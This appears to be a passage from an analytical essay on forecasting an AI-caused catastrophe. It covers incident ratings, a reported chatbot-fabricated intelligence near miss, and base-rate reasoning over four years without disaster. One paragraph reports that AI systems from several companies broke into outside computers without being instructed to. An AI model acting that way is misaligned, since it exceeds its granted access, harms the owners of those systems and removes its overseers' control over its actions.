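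A forecaster who uses smaller incidents to estimate the chance of a catastrophe needs consistent ratings of how serious each incident was. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that uses language models to make these ratings. In a pilot test, its researchers compared eight models with two human experts on ten incidents. Ten cases are too few to show how well the models rate the rare, severe incidents that matter most to the estimate. Even with perfect ratings, the forecaster would still have to assume that large disasters follow the same pattern as small ones.

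Near misses can provide more evidence about large disasters. In September 2026, CNN reported that American forces had prepared to board a Chinese ship because an intelligence report said it was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. Officials discovered just in time that someone had produced the report with a chatbot and that it was wrong. Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026) quotes an article by Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, two critics of the AI industry, who noted that no other major outlet had verified the story. If the story is true, it should raise estimates of how often AI errors create dangerous situations and slightly reduce estimates of how often those situations end in disaster.

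### Whether the record is reassuring

The record counts against predictions of immediate disaster. Someone who gave a catastrophe an even chance in each year since late 2022 would have put the probability of four years without one at 1 in 16. People send language models billions of requests a day, so the average risk per request must be tiny. A disaster with 50 deaths would leave plenty of witnesses, so observer selection cannot explain why nobody has recorded a clear case.

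People can also intervene before an AI error becomes a disaster, as they reportedly did with the Chinese ship. Companies and governments have sometimes acted before any catastrophe. Anthropic voluntarily held back its Mythos model, and in June 2026 the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of the company's models. If warnings keep leading to precautions, the risk per use could fall faster than use grows.

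But most people who expect a catastrophe would also have predicted four years without one. A constant chance of about 4% a year adds up to a 62% chance by 2050, the experts' median, and would produce four years without a catastrophe 85% of the time. A rate ten times lower would do so 98% of the time. The record therefore favors the lower rate by a factor of only about 1.15, which should barely change the view of anyone who had good reasons for the higher one.

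Much of that record also comes from chatbots that could only answer questions, while newer systems can act on their own. Reason reported that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their AI systems had broken into outside computers without being instructed to. Agents with these abilities and wide access to infrastructure or weapons have no comparable record of safe use.

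The absence of an AI catastrophe so far is even less reassuring for forecasts that run to 2050. An estimate somewhat above one half for an AI-driven event with 50 deaths by then is defensible, but it has to be based on knowledge of how such an event could happen, because the record so far gives little support to that figure or to a much lower one. The record is even weaker evidence about an event with a million deaths, since even at a 1% chance per year, there would be a 96% chance of no such event in the past four years.

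The first AI catastrophe may already have happened. If the Pentagon's findings show that Maven supplied the outdated target in Minab, and that the school would otherwise have been safe, it happened on February 28, 2026.
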